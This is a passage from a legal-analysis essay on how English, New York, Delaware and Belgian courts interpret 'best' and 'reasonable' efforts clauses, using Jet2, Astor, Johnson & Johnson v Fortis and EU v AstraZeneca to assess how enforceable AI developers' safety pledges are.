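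The amount of effort can therefore stay open. Nobody had to work out in 2005 how many late flights the airport must handle or how much it must lose on them. But the object of the effort has to be clear enough for a court to tell whether the airport was working towards it. Moore-Bick found the other promise's words about a "cost base" "too opaque" to interpret with confidence, and left their meaning undecided because the first promise settled the case. The two sides had agreed that "best" and "all reasonable" endeavours meant the same thing, so one promise was clearer to him than the other because of its object, not the level of effort it required.

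Longmore stated a general rule that a promise of best endeavours is usually enforceable unless its object is "too vague or elusive" to be a legal duty, or the parties gave no criteria for assessing the effort.

Lord Justice Lewison dissented. He thought a court cannot judge the object of the promise separately from the range of efforts it might require, and should not look only at the dispute that happened to arise. A&O Shearman's *Court of Appeal interprets best endeavours obligation* (2012) quotes his example of whether the duty to promote Jet2 would also entitle it to "first pick" of take-off and landing slots ahead of other airlines. The letter did not settle that question or the one about opening hours. Lewison thought that when a contract does not deal with a topic, however important, the normal conclusion is that the contract does not cover it. He accused the trial judge of "making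 the contract" for the parties. Littleton Chambers' *Best Endeavours and Reasonable Endeavours*, a barristers' commentary, finds that criticism hard to dispute.

The majority's reading does not answer Lewison's fair question about slots, but a court can find that some conduct breaches a promise without defining everything the promise requires. The trial judge had found that flying outside normal hours was essential to Jet2's business, so a 9 pm closing time directly undermined what the airport had promised to promote. Some conduct can just as clearly breach a safety pledge whose limits are vague. The dissent is stronger where a court has less background to help it interpret the promise. In 2004 and 2005, the airport had given Jet2 presentations that identified the airline's need for a flexible base, and these helped the judge decide what the parties meant. The public has usually had no such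 discussions with an AI developer.

### Cost and past practice

The airport also argued that it need not act against its own commercial interests. English judges had accepted this argument in cases where the promise was to get something from a third party, such as a planning agreement with a local council. Mackie thought those cases were different because the airport controlled its own opening hours. A right to stop performing whenever performance became unprofitable would be "the ultimate exclusion clause". On appeal, Longmore said that someone who promises best endeavours must expect some expense, so cost "cannot be a trump card" (Mondaq's *English contract law best endeavours revisited*). But both judges in the majority said the airport would not have to keep losing money if it became clear that Jet2 could never run low-cost flights from Blackpool at a profit.

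A developer likewise controls its own staffing and computing budgets, so lack of profit would be a weak excuse for neglecting a safety pledge. Evidence that the pledged research could not succeed would be a better excuse.

Longmore also gave weight to the four years in which late flights had caused no trouble. He said that once performance has begun, the party that wants to change the status quo should have to justify doing so. Lewison objected that this came close to using later conduct to interpret the contract, which English law does not allow (HSF Kramer's *Court of Appeal decision on best endeavours clause* (2012)). Mackie had also treated those flights as irrelevant to what the letter meant. The objection is sound about meaning, but past practice is still good evidence of what a party can do. Suppose a developer publishes safety tests for four models and then stops. The earlier reports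 don't prove that it had pledged a fifth, but if it had, they make it hard for the developer to argue that publishing was impractical.

### How rarely English courts give up on a clause

Leggatt (2017), in *Astor Management AG & Anor v Atalaya Mining Plc & Ors*, followed the majority's approach and went further. The buyers of a dormant Spanish copper mine had promised to use "all reasonable endeavours" to obtain a senior loan (one that ranks ahead of other debts) and to restart mining by the end of 2010. The loan would help trigger payments of at least €43.8 million to the sellers. The buyers did not receive their permits until July 2015, and by then they had raised the money for the restart by issuing shares. When the sellers sued, the buyers argued that no court could judge which lender they should have pursued or what interest rate they should have accepted.

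Leggatt replied that finding a clause too uncertain to enforce is "a last resort". People who choose the word "reasonable" are "deliberately inviting the court to make a value judgment". He accepted that judges should be slow to second-guess business decisions, but the burden of proof already deals with that problem, because a party who sues over a fine judgment will probably fail to prove its case. In other cases the lack of effort "may be obvious". The sellers in *Astor* lost because they could not prove that the shareholders who bought new shares would have made a senior loan instead.

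The buyers had also argued that their duty ended with the 2010 date. Leggatt treated the date as a target, and as the earliest day on which a breach could occur. If the duty had ended then, the buyers would have done best to agree to the earliest possible deadline, miss it and walk away. The continuing duty did not require unlimited spending, since the money already spent helps to determine which further steps are reasonable. On this reading, a developer that promises its best efforts to meet a goal by a certain date must continue those efforts if it misses the date.

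Courts can still find an efforts clause too vague to enforce. Mondaq's *Clause requiring parties to agree to use reasonable endeavours to agree* describes *Salem v. Salem* (2024), a family dispute over a trading business in West Africa. The High Court refused to enforce the relatives' promise to use reasonable endeavours to agree on a process for an expert to value and divide the business. Even if the object was clear, each side in a negotiation may pursue its own interests, so the court had no standard for judging whether someone had bargained unreasonably. By the same reasoning, a developer's promise to try to agree on safety rules with a government commits it to very little.

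### New York's demand for objective criteria

New York judges ask for "objective criteria" or "clear guidelines" for measuring effort, but they disagree about where the criteria have to come from. Hall and Archer (2023), in *Commercial division update*, trace this disagreement through the Appellate Division, the state's intermediate appeals court, which is divided into four regional departments.

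On the strict view, a best-efforts promise is enforceable only if the contract includes a standard for judging performance. The First Department, which covers Manhattan, took this view in *StoreRunner v. CBS* (2004). It refused to enforce a best-efforts promise because the contract "did not set forth objective criteria" for measuring the defendants' efforts.

The court in *Glanzer v. Air Line Pilots Association* (2013) reached the opposite result. A pilots' union had promised its investment banker that it would use best efforts to find a third party to pay the banker's fee. The contract had no guidelines for judging those efforts, so the trial judge, Marcy Friedman, looked at how the union had negotiated such payments under earlier contracts with the same banker. The union might have departed from that practice, and she left it for trial to decide whether it had a good reason.

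Judges in the Commercial Division, the trial courts for business disputes, generally take Friedman's side. In *Chocolate Factory v. Chocolate Partners* (2014), one judge used government regulations and a guidebook to decide what a promise of best efforts to obtain a tax benefit required. The company responsible had applied on time but left the application incomplete and ignored several notices about this. Hall and Archer warn that such a win may not survive an appeal.

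The looser view has better support. New York's highest court enforced a best-efforts clause without written criteria in *Van Valkenburgh*, and the federal judges in *Bloor* measured Falstaff against similar brewers even though the contract didn't mention them. The strict view also makes it easy for a party to escape a promise by drafting it badly.

### Whether "best" requires more than "reasonable"

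Drafters tend to assume that each wording sets a different level of obligation. The law firm Farleys ranks "best endeavours" as the most demanding, followed by "all reasonable", "commercially reasonable" and plain "reasonable". According to *Reasonable Endeavours*, a guide by the law firm CMS, "best" means exhausting every reasonable course of action short of bankruptcy, while "reasonable" means taking one reasonable course without sacrificing commercial interests.

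English judges support parts of this ranking. In *Brooke Homes v. Portfolio* (2021), as Browne Jacobson report, the judge suggested that taking one reasonable path might satisfy "reasonable endeavours", whereas "all reasonable endeavours" usually requires taking all of them. He saw little practical difference between "all reasonable" and "best", though "best" is somewhat more likely to require a commercial sacrifice. The judge in *CPC v. Qatari Diar* (2010) refused to equate the two phrases, but the clause there also contained the words "but commercially prudent" (SCL's *A Variety of Endeavours*). The court in *Jet2* did not decide the question because the parties had agreed there was no difference. Lewison's own textbook on contracts calls it only "probable" that "best" is more onerous than "reasonable".

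American courts give the ranking less support. Miller, in *Best Efforts?* (2006), found that some courts set a different standard for each wording while others treated them all alike. He quotes a 2002 guide for practitioners whose author knew of no case in which a court had held "commercially reasonable efforts" to be a less strict standard than "best efforts". Most courts do require more under a best-efforts clause than the good faith required in every contract. A New York appeals court held in *Kroboth v. Brent* (1995) that best efforts means pursuing "all reasonable methods", which is very close to what English lawyers mean by "all reasonable endeavours". A minority of courts equate best efforts with good faith, and Miller objects that this makes the clause redundant.

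The choice of adjective is therefore weak evidence of how much effort a party owes. Safety pledges often avoid this vocabulary. The White House commitments, for example, use the phrase "prioritizing research", which appears in none of the rankings.

### Two questions to ask of any promise to try

Longmore's rule tests whether the object of the promise is clear and whether there is any standard for judging the effort. Two invented clauses show how it works.

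The first reads: "The company will use reasonable efforts to have an outside laboratory test each new model for biological-weapons risks before release." The object is clear, because a laboratory either tested the model before release or did not. A court could also use several yardsticks to judge the company's efforts, including what it arranged for earlier models, what its competitors arrange, and how many laboratories can do the work. A company that never contacted a laboratory has plainly failed. Leggatt would expect a claim to fail if it depended on a fine judgment, such as whether the company should have hired a different laboratory. The clause passes, although a judge who followed *StoreRunner* would want it to state the yardstick, as some of the contracts discussed in later sections do.

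The second reads: "The company will use its best efforts to make AI a force for human flourishing." It has the stronger adjective but fails both questions. A company that delayed a model for more testing could say it was serving human flourishing, and so could a company that released the same model early to help doctors. These opposite decisions fit the object equally well, so a court could not tell which counted as effort. Comparing the company's budget with a competitor's would not help.

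## Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis: effort measured against the company's own priority projects

Companies that expect a dispute over effort can write a standard for measuring it into the contract. In 2019 the American healthcare company Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, and promised to work as hard on Auris's robots as on its own priority devices. J&J paid $3.4 billion upfront and agreed to pay up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached ten milestones. The robots reached none of the milestones, and J&J paid nothing more.

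Fortis Advisors sued J&J on behalf of Auris's former shareholders. After a trial in *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson* (2024), Vice Chancellor Lori Will of the Delaware Court of Chancery found that J&J had broken its promise and awarded more than $1 billion. In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of that decision in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*.

The contract used an inward standard, which measures a company's effort against its effort on its own comparable projects. Falstaff had proposed such a comparison in *Bloor*, and Friendly had treated it as the minimum, but J&J and Auris made it the standard itself. A pledge to "prioritize" safety research could be judged by the same comparison.

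### How the two sides chose the yardstick

Auris had two robots. Monarch guided a thin scope through the airways to find and treat lung cancer. iPlatform was a six-armed operating-room robot meant to compete with the market leader, da Vinci. Auris's chief executive, Frederic Moll, had developed da Vinci at an earlier company, Intuitive Surgical. J&J was building its own rival to da Vinci, Verb, which was years behind schedule. Auris worried that J&J would favour Verb after the sale, so it accepted milestone payments in place of upfront cash only in return for a promise about the effort J&J would make.

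Auris's draft would have required J&J to match the effort of "a company in the medical devices industry of comparable size and resources", and Auris had Intuitive in mind. J&J proposed measuring effort against its own practice instead, and assured Auris that its standards were higher than the industry's. Auris agreed but asked to add the word "priority" as further protection.

The final clause required "commercially reasonable efforts", which it defined as effort and resources "consistent with the usual practice" of J&J for "priority medical device products of similar commercial potential at a similar stage". J&J had to direct that effort at achieving each regulatory milestone. A separate clause barred J&J from acting to avoid the milestone payments or considering their cost in its decisions.

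Measuring a buyer's efforts against its own practice usually favours the buyer, as Will explained, because the buyer can point to what it has done before. In this contract it favoured the seller, because J&J set itself high standards and reserved the highest for priority devices. The phrase "commercially reasonable" mattered much less. Will noted that Delaware courts treat the common efforts phrases as largely interchangeable, so carefully drafting what the buyer must do matters more than which phrase the contract uses.

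### What J&J did to iPlatform

The contract did not define a "priority medical device". J&J identified only one comparable product, Velys, a robot for orthopaedic surgery, so Will compared how J&J treated Velys with how it treated iPlatform.

On the day the purchase closed, Peter Shen, J&J's head of research and development for medical devices, wrote that Verb's milestones were "our No. 1 priority". Four days later, Shen drafted a plan to assess Verb and iPlatform against each other. J&J had already capped its annual robotics budget at $500 million to $600 million, which was not enough to develop both.

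In the contest, which J&J named Project Manhattan, eight surgeons tried the two robots on seven operations. Auris took more than 80 people off their normal work to prepare a prototype that was only months old. Its lead engineer compared the hasty repairs to "Band-Aids, duct tape, and baling wire". Both robots completed every operation and J&J judged iPlatform more promising, but the contest had set iPlatform's development back. Will held that Project Manhattan by itself broke the promise, because J&J would not have made a priority device compete with another robot to avoid cancellation.

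J&J then merged the two programmes, although an internal forecast showed that this would add a year. More than 200 Verb employees moved to iPlatform, where they outnumbered the existing software team and insisted on rewriting its code. Within a year every engineer on Auris's original clinical engineering team for iPlatform had left.

J&J also interfered with the plan for regulatory approval. Makers of surgical robots usually seek approval for a basic version that performs simple operations, then add harder ones. The milestones followed that order. Moll asked to start with operations that iPlatform already performed well, but J&J insisted on a complex gastric bypass, which would help sell its surgical instruments.

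In April 2020 J&J wrote the value of the milestones down to zero in its accounts and recorded a gain of about $984 million. It told Auris employees that the milestones had been "canceled" and replaced their bonuses with new ones tied to different targets. By the end of 2021 it had shelved iPlatform without submitting it for approval.

| | Velys | iPlatform |
|---|---|---|
| Route to approval | A simple first version with one use | A complex operation first, against Auris's wishes |
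| Contest with another J&J robot | None | Project Manhattan |
| Forced merger with another programme | None | Merged with Verb |
| Staff bonuses | Cash for rapid regulatory clearance | Contract milestones replaced by later or different targets |

Velys is only one comparator, and J&J may never have had a reason to test it against another of its robots. But the finding also rested on J&J's own documents, which showed that it knew the contest and the merger would hold iPlatform back. Fortis had to prove the breach on the balance of the evidence, without the burden shift that Friendly had used in *Bloor*.

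### Large budgets and poor results

J&J answered that it had spent far more on iPlatform than on Velys, and that it had invested more than $2.25 billion in the Auris programme from 2019 to 2022. Will found that this total included $112 million for the Verb robot and instrument research, $90 million to buy the rest of Verb, and $89 million in legal fees, some of them for this lawsuit. J&J had spent a third of the total after abandoning iPlatform. It had promised to pursue particular milestones, and spending heavily on robotics in general did not fulfil that promise.

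AI developers describe their safety budgets in similarly broad terms. A figure for "safety" might cover content moderation, cybersecurity and legal compliance as well as the research the company pledged to do. An outsider applying Will's test needs to know how much the company spent on the pledged work and when.

The same trial also produced an example of adequate effort. Fortis lost its claims over two Monarch milestones. One required approval by the end of 2020 for treating urinary conditions. The team working on it was 15% understaffed and lacked part of its funding, while the Velys team had received the staff and money it asked for. Will still found no breach. J&J had put Monarch's lung version first, and it could not seek approval for the urinary version until the lung version was approved, so work on the lung version also advanced the urinary one.

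The other Monarch milestone depended on a J&J catheter that destroys diseased tissue with microwave energy. After a patient in a study of the catheter died, J&J tried to persuade the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it did not need special permission for lung studies. The FDA disagreed, and J&J missed the deadline. Fortis argued that J&J should have started a new study at once. Will concluded that the strategy failed but was reasonable at the time, because success would have brought the milestone closer.

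A standard based on a company's own priority projects therefore does not require the company to staff every project identically or to make decisions that look good in hindsight. J&J was trying to reach the Monarch milestones, but it took steps that it knew would make the iPlatform milestones harder to reach.

### Why profit and competition were no excuse

J&J's main argument on appeal was that its duty to treat iPlatform as a priority was qualified by ten factors that the contract allowed it to "take into account". These included safety, the difficulty of getting approval, competing products, and expected profit. On that reading, Project Manhattan was an investigation of safety and competitiveness, and the gastric bypass decision was about profit.

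The Delaware Supreme Court rejected this reading because of the clause's structure. The contract first required effort to achieve the milestones, then set the level of that effort by J&J's practice for priority devices, and then let J&J weigh the ten factors. The factors let J&J "choose among reasonable paths toward achieving the milestones", but not undermine the milestones for the sake of other business goals. Otherwise, J&J could have treated iPlatform in ways it would never have treated Velys, and the word "priority" would have had no effect.

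An internal email made J&J's position worse. J&J's chief executive, Alex Gorsky, had asked why the combined robot was worth less than the two robots separately. The head of medical devices, Ashley McEvoy, replied that the combined figure improved "when you consider what will also happen with contingent payment", meaning that the merger looked better if J&J never had to make that payment to Auris's shareholders. J&J called this an ordinary assessment of profitability, but the contract expressly forbade it to count that saving.

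Will also doubted that J&J's choices made commercial sense. Starting with a simple version would have let J&J learn which features were valuable before paying for a full product. J&J had followed that approach with Velys, and Gorsky had asked for it with Verb.

Commercial pressure is the most likely excuse for neglecting an AI safety pledge. For example, a developer might promise to treat a safety project as a priority, then move its researchers to a product because a rival has released a better model. The developer may consider competition when deciding how to pursue the safety project, such as which experiments to run first, but not when deciding whether to keep treating it as a priority. A project that loses its priority whenever a competitor appears is no different from any other project. A developer that wants such an exception can write it into the pledge, where readers can see it.

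### A change the parties could have foreseen

J&J won on one important point. Each regulatory milestone specifically required "510(k) premarket notification", rather than FDA approval by any route. The 510(k) route is for devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. New kinds of device with no such equivalent can use another route, called De Novo, which usually requires more data and a longer review.

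In August 2019, four months after the purchase closed, the FDA told J&J that it would no longer accept new surgical robots through the 510(k) route. It confirmed in January 2020 that iPlatform could use De Novo. J&J itself estimated a delay of about sixty days, well within the five months of slack Auris had built into the schedule. J&J nevertheless cited the change as its reason for writing off the milestones.

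Will dealt with this through the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which is part of every contract under Delaware law and bars either side from acting arbitrarily or unreasonably to deprive the other of the benefits of the deal. She held that the FDA's change had left a gap in the contract, and that the covenant required J&J to seek De Novo approval and to count it as meeting the first milestone, worth $400 million.

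The Supreme Court reversed this part of her decision. The covenant covers only developments that nobody could have anticipated, not those "the parties simply failed to consider". In October 2018, before the sale, the FDA had told Auris it was unclear whether the 510(k) route suited iPlatform. The next month the agency publicly announced plans to modernise that route. The contract also referred to possible FDA "developments" and included a warning that the payments might never come.

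Fortis stressed Will's finding that 510(k) had been the "only logical pathway" when the parties signed. The court answered that this showed the change was unlikely, not that it was unforeseeable. It relied partly on an earlier case, *Cincinnati SMSA v. Cincinnati Bell*, in which a partner had agreed not to compete in "Cellular Service", which the contract defined by the licences existing at the time. The regulator later created a new class of licence for mobile communications, and the court in that case refused to extend the ban to it.

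This rule is strict, and Auris had some reason to feel secure. When it contacted the FDA after the November announcement, the FDA said the 510(k) route would remain appropriate for iPlatform. But the De Novo route already existed when the parties signed, and they could have covered it with a few extra words. Holmes, Halper and colleagues advise future sellers to include alternative or successor routes in their milestone definitions, in *Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract*.

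The change did not release J&J from the remaining iPlatform milestones. Once the FDA had approved a first version through De Novo, that version could serve as the existing device for later 510(k) applications. J&J's express promise of effort covered those later milestones, so it still had to seek De Novo approval as a step towards them. A promise of effort can require steps that nobody listed in advance, but only towards the agreed goal.

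The difference matters for pledges about AI, where methods go out of date quickly. Suppose a developer pledges to publish every new model's score on a named safety test, and the test becomes so easy that all models pass it. The court's reasoning gives no ground for demanding a harder test, because everyone in the field knows that tests become too easy over time. If the developer had pledged its best efforts to measure a particular danger, it would have to look for another way to do so.

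The covenant also requires a party with contractual discretion over something central to use it reasonably and in good faith, though J&J's appeal did not involve this use. In *Blish v. Thompson Automatic Arms*, a contract let an underwriter cancel a sale if "in [its] absolute judgment" market conditions made the sale inadvisable, and the court still required the judgment to be honest. Both uses of the covenant require a contract, so a pledge that is not legally binding carries no implied covenant.

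### The undisclosed death

Fortis lost its contract claim over the Monarch catheter but won a fraud claim about the same milestone. On a call on 24 January 2019, Gorsky told Moll the $100 million milestone was so certain that J&J regarded it as an "effective up front" payment. A patient in the catheter study had died the previous month, the FDA had opened an inspection, and J&J's negotiators had known for ten days. Auris learned of the death only after the sale closed.

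J&J pointed to internal estimates that the milestone still had an 85% chance of being met. The Supreme Court held that reckless indifference to the truth is enough for fraud, and that Will could reasonably find it on these facts. A clause limiting remedies after the sale did not protect J&J either. Potter Anderson's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* explains that Delaware bars this kind of fraud claim only if the deceived party expressly disclaimed reliance on statements outside the contract, which Auris had not done.

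J&J had also praised its own skills and resources and promised a "light touch" in running Auris, but Will found these broader assurances too vague and aspirational to count as fraud. Much of what AI developers announce about safety is more like those assurances than like Gorsky's statement, which concerned a specific milestone and hid a specific fact.

### From $1 billion to $811 million

Nobody could know whether iPlatform would have reached its milestones if J&J had kept its promise. Will therefore multiplied each missed payment by the milestone's chance of success, using a blend of the two sides' pre-merger estimates.

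| Milestones | Payment if achieved | Estimated chance | Damages in 2024 | After the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First iPlatform milestone | $400 million | 75% | $300 million | Nothing |
| Five later milestones | $750 million | 80% | $600 million | $600 million |
| Monarch catheter (fraud) | $100 million | Not used in this form | $60.9 million | $60.9 million |

The appeal removed the $300 million for the first milestone. *Strategic Earnout Drafting Implications from Delaware Supreme Court in J&J/Auris* (Java, 2026) gives the same figure. With interest, the rest came to about $811 million in the final judgment of 26 January 2026, an amount both sides agreed to. Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented Fortis, says this is the largest award in Delaware's history in a dispute over milestone payments.

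The Falstaff court estimated damages from the sales of similar beers. Will had no similar robot to observe, but she had the forecasts J&J made while deciding how much to pay, when it had strong reason to be accurate. After the lawsuit began, J&J argued that technical flaws had doomed iPlatform from the start. Will gave this argument little weight, because J&J had examined the robot closely before buying it and had not mentioned such flaws when it wrote off the milestones. Forecasts written before a dispute would be similarly useful for judging a safety pledge. If a developer once estimated that a project would take two years with a certain number of staff, it will struggle to argue later that the project was always impossible.

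### When the two yardsticks disagree

Other Delaware contracts measure the buyer's efforts against those of other companies. Will cites *Himawan v. Cephalon* (2024), where the agreement required the efforts of "a company with substantially the same resources and expertise" as the buyer. The European Union's vaccine contract with AstraZeneca, made during an emergency, also measured effort against other companies.

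An outward clause spares the seller from relying on the buyer's own habits, but it requires other companies to compare with the buyer. In *Neurvana v. Balt* (2020), the seller of a medical product sued under such a clause, and the court dismissed the claim because the complaint had not identified any. Claims under inward clauses can fail for a similar reason. In *Banas v. Volcano* (2014), a federal court in California applying Delaware law stressed that the comparison needed a relevant product of the buyer's own, and the sellers had not identified an adequate one.

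The outcome of a case can depend on whether a company's effort is compared with its own priority projects or with the efforts of similar companies. Suppose an AI developer promises reasonable efforts to build a tool that detects when its models deceive their users, and assigns 15 researchers and 2% of its computing power to the project. Its own priority projects at the same stage usually get 60 researchers and 10%. Other developers of its size give this kind of research 5 researchers and 0.5%.

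If the promise refers to the developer's usual practice for priority projects, the developer has probably failed, because it has given the tool a quarter of the usual staff and a fifth of the usual computing power. It would need a good explanation, such as that the work is at an early stage and more people could not speed it up. The developer has done well if the promise refers to the practice of similar companies, since it has given the tool three times their staff and four times their computing power.

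Comparison with industry practice is the stricter test for a developer that spends very little on all its projects while the rest of the industry spends heavily on safety. But leading AI developers put enormous resources into their main products, so comparison with their own priority projects will often be stricter for them, provided that the pledge promises priority.

It is also the harder one for outsiders to apply. The two sides in *Fortis* produced more than 1.5 million documents and questioned witnesses for 78 days before the trial, and much of the case against J&J came from its internal emails and presentations. The public can see some signs of a developer's priorities, such as release dates, job advertisements and the departure of senior researchers, but not how the developer divides its staff and chips between projects.

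## European Commission v. AstraZeneca: best reasonable efforts on a product still being developed

When the European Union ordered 300 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca in August 2020, nobody knew whether the vaccine would work. The company therefore promised its best reasonable efforts, which the contract measured against the conduct of similar companies. Deliveries soon fell far behind, and in June 2021 a judge in Brussels had to decide how much of the shortfall was AstraZeneca's fault. A developer that pledges AI safety research faces a similar uncertainty because it cannot know in advance what the research will achieve.

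### What AstraZeneca promised

The European Commission, the EU's executive, signed the *Advance Purchase Agreement* (2020) with AstraZeneca on behalf of the member states on 27 August 2020, while the company was still testing the vaccine with the University of Oxford. The Commission agreed to pay €336 million early on, and AstraZeneca agreed to supply the doses at cost, which the two sides estimated at €870 million. The agreement required AstraZeneca to use its "Best Reasonable Efforts" to make the doses in the EU and deliver them once regulators had authorised the vaccine.

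Green (2021) points out in *What the AstraZeneca agreement actually says* that English contracts tend to leave the meaning of phrases like "best reasonable efforts" to a court. This contract defined the phrase, requiring AstraZeneca to make the effort that a company of similar size, infrastructure and resources would make in developing and manufacturing a vaccine at the same stage, "having regard to the urgent need for a Vaccine to end a global pandemic". The definition also took efficacy and safety into account, so urgency did not permit careless testing.

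The contract's plan of manufacturing sites counted British sites as part of the EU. AstraZeneca warranted that it had no obligation to anyone else that conflicted with the contract or would prevent it from performing in full. The contract excused delays caused by competing agreements only if the European Commission itself had made those agreements.

AstraZeneca had promised Britain priority. Schanze (2021), in *Best Efforts in the Taxonomy of Obligation*, traces this promise to a May 2020 contract between the company's British subsidiary and the University of Oxford, which gave Britain priority for 100 million doses. The subsidiary signed a matching agreement with the British government in the last week of August, the same week its parent company signed with the EU.

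### The missing doses

According to the European Court of Auditors, AstraZeneca told the Commission on 4 December 2020 that it could not deliver all the doses due in the first quarter of 2021. It delivered about 30 million of the 120 million planned. JD Supra's *Best Reasonable Efforts to end a global pandemic* attributes the shortfall to a plant in Seneffe, Belgium, where the cells used to produce the vaccine multiplied less than expected.

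AstraZeneca's chief executive, Pascal Soriot, told an Italian newspaper in January 2021 that the company had "no obligations, just best efforts", as EU Reporter recounts. The Commission disagreed and went to court in April, asking for an emergency order that would make AstraZeneca catch up by the summer.

The table gives running totals. Many reports of the case leave out the first 30.2 million doses, so they describe a demand for 90 million and an order for 50 million.

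| | Total doses | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Planned for the first quarter | 120 million | End of March 2021 |
| Delivered in the first quarter | 30.2 million | End of March 2021 |
| Demanded by the Commission | 120 million, then 300 million | End of June, then end of September 2021 |
| Delivered by the day of the order | More than 70 million | 18 June 2021 |
| Ordered by the court | 80.2 million | 27 September 2021 |
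| Agreed in the settlement | 300 million | End of March 2022 |

### What the judge held against the company

The judge agreed with AstraZeneca that it owed a duty of effort and had not guaranteed a result. According to Posenato (2021), *O contrato EU-AstraZeneca e a controvérsia nos tribunais belgas*, the judge then found that the Commission had not shown that AstraZeneca did less than another drug company would reasonably have done to produce all 300 million doses on time. The Commission therefore lost the largest part of its claim.

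The Commission succeeded because of a single decision by AstraZeneca, which had reserved for Britain the whole output of a plant run by Oxford Biomedica, one of the sites in the contract. The European Commission's *Belgian Court orders AstraZeneca to deliver vaccine doses to the EU* (2021) translates the key passages of the order. The Oxford plant's yield was twice that of the plants supplying the EU, and two of those plants were in difficulty. The judge reasoned that a normally diligent and prudent drug company, in the same health crisis, would not have chosen to deprive the EU of its most productive site's entire output. The judge found that AstraZeneca "intentionally chose not to use the means at its disposal". The auditors' account of the order also mentions Halix, a Dutch plant, but the passages the Commission quotes concentrate on Oxford.

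AstraZeneca answered that its British sites were mainly meant to serve its British contract, according to the Associated Press's *EU, AstraZeneca reach deal to end vaccine delivery dispute* (2021). That reason does not excuse the decision, because the company had listed the Oxford site in its EU contract and had warranted that no other promise would impede its performance. The judge found that it had apparently broken the warranty deliberately. She also criticised it for not being fully open about its agreements with others or its production problems.

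The contract gave the EU no priority over other customers and no exclusive right to any doses, and the judge did not hold otherwise. This is consistent with the finding about Oxford that AstraZeneca could supply Britain from the plant, but not with its entire output while the EU's order went unfilled. The judge did not say what share the EU should have had. She attributed part of the delay to the difficulties of an unprecedented crisis rather than to AstraZeneca.

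### Why both sides claimed to have won

The court ordered AstraZeneca to deliver 15 million doses by 26 July, 20 million by 23 August and 15 million by 27 September. It set a penalty of €10 for each missing dose, or €500 million if the company delivered none. The Commission had asked for €10 per dose per day, DW reports.

The penalty put less money at risk than it appears to, about €100 million at most. Doses delivered since the end of March counted towards the 50 million, and AstraZeneca had already supplied more than 40 million of them, leaving at most about 10 million. In a statement on MFN, a Swedish site for company announcements, AstraZeneca said it would pass the court's final target by the end of June, three months early.

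The company's top lawyer, Jeffrey Pott, added that it had "fully complied" with the contract, which the finding about Oxford contradicts. The Commission announced that AstraZeneca had "grossly and intentionally breached" the agreement, but its summary left out the judge's conclusion that the Commission had not proved its case on the full 300 million doses. The Commission had won the argument about the Oxford plant but lost the one about quantities. The judge made AstraZeneca pay 70% of the legal costs, according to EU Reporter (2021).

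The Commission had also filed a second lawsuit in May to get a full hearing of the dispute. The two sides settled on 3 September, weeks before the next hearings. AstraZeneca (2021) committed to deliver 60 million more doses by the end of September, 75 million by the end of the year and 65 million by the end of March 2022. The Commission dropped its claims for compensation, and no court gave a final ruling.

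The settlement also set rebates for late delivery, which the Law Society of Ireland's *Deal ends legal row between EU and AstraZeneca* (2021) lists as 10% of a dose's cost for one month's delay, 25% for two months and 40% for three months or more. Goldberg recommends this kind of term in place of a vague standard. By September 2021 AstraZeneca knew that the vaccine worked and how fast its plants could make it, so the rebates were easier to agree on than they would have been a year earlier.

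### Uncertain research and unused means

The judge considered the causes of the shortfall separately. Low yields at a new plant are a normal risk of making a new vaccine quickly, and the Commission could not show that a better company would have avoided them. But AstraZeneca chose to send a working plant's output elsewhere, and that would have been the same choice even if the other plants had met their targets.

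The same division applies to research. Suppose a developer pledges its best efforts to find a way to detect deception in its models, and assigns a specialist team to the work. If two years of experiments fail, the failure does not show that the developer broke its pledge. But if the developer moves the whole team to a product launch after two months, it has stopped trying, and it cannot defend itself by saying that the experiments might have failed anyway.

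A large shortfall alone does not show which kind of cause produced it. Janssen, another large manufacturer with a new vaccine, had also delivered only a third of its promised doses to the EU by the end of June 2021, about the same proportion as AstraZeneca. This supports the judge's caution about the 300 million doses. The Commission did not sue Janssen, which had kept it informed about its production problems and its attempts to solve them. Janssen's example suggests that developers who report difficulties as they arise give outsiders some reason to believe they are trying.

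A contract can excuse the choice AstraZeneca made. The EU's agreement with CureVac, a German company developing another vaccine, listed circumstances that could limit the effort CureVac owed, including the yield of the process, the availability of cash and the company's "commitments to other purchasers". With that wording, AstraZeneca would have had a much better defence over Oxford. Schanze doubts that the Commission should have accepted such terms, because they covered matters within the company's control.

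Schanze also criticises the use of one efforts clause for every stage of the work. A promise to try suits the search for a vaccine and the trials, which may fail. Making and delivering an approved vaccine is still difficult, but the parties can describe that work in detail and say who bears each risk. Safety pledges often combine similar stages. A developer cannot promise that a new method of testing models will succeed, but once it has a working method, it can promise to test every model that way and publish the results.

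### How urgency changes the standard

The definition required AstraZeneca to act as a similar company would, taking the urgency of the pandemic into account. The judge also took the crisis into account when she asked what a prudent company would have done in "the same circumstances of a health crisis". In ordinary times, a manufacturer might reasonably reserve a factory for an earlier customer while a later one waited. That is harder to defend if the manufacturer knew when it signed the later contract that the customer needed the product to end lockdowns.

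The order is only modest evidence that urgency raises the effort required. The judge did not say how much extra effort the crisis demanded, and AstraZeneca might have lost over Oxford even without the crisis, since the contract named that site. The contract's wording is better evidence, because it shows two well-advised parties treating urgency as a reason to expect more effort. UNIDROIT's model rule leads to the same result without special wording, because an emergency is one of the circumstances relevant under the rule.

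Brabners' *EU vs AstraZeneca*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the definition refers to a global pandemic, which a dose given in Britain also helps to end. This is a difficulty for the Commission, but it is a reason to share doses among countries that need them, not to send one country the entire output of the best plant.

A developer that announces a safety programme by warning that dangerous systems may arrive within a few years has itself said that the work is urgent. It can hardly claim later that the work could wait, or that a small team working at an ordinary pace was enough. But the vaccine contract combined urgency with efficacy and safety, so it doesn't support a developer that meets a deadline by running careless tests.

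### How much a provisional Belgian order can prove

The order is a weak precedent. A single judge made it under article 584 of the Belgian Judicial Code, which allows provisional decisions in urgent cases after a first look at the merits. Maier-Lohmann (2021) explains in *EU v. AstraZeneca* that the order would not have bound the court in the second lawsuit. He also faults the judge for not discussing which law applied. The parties chose Belgian law, but this arguably includes a United Nations convention on international sales, which the order does not mention.

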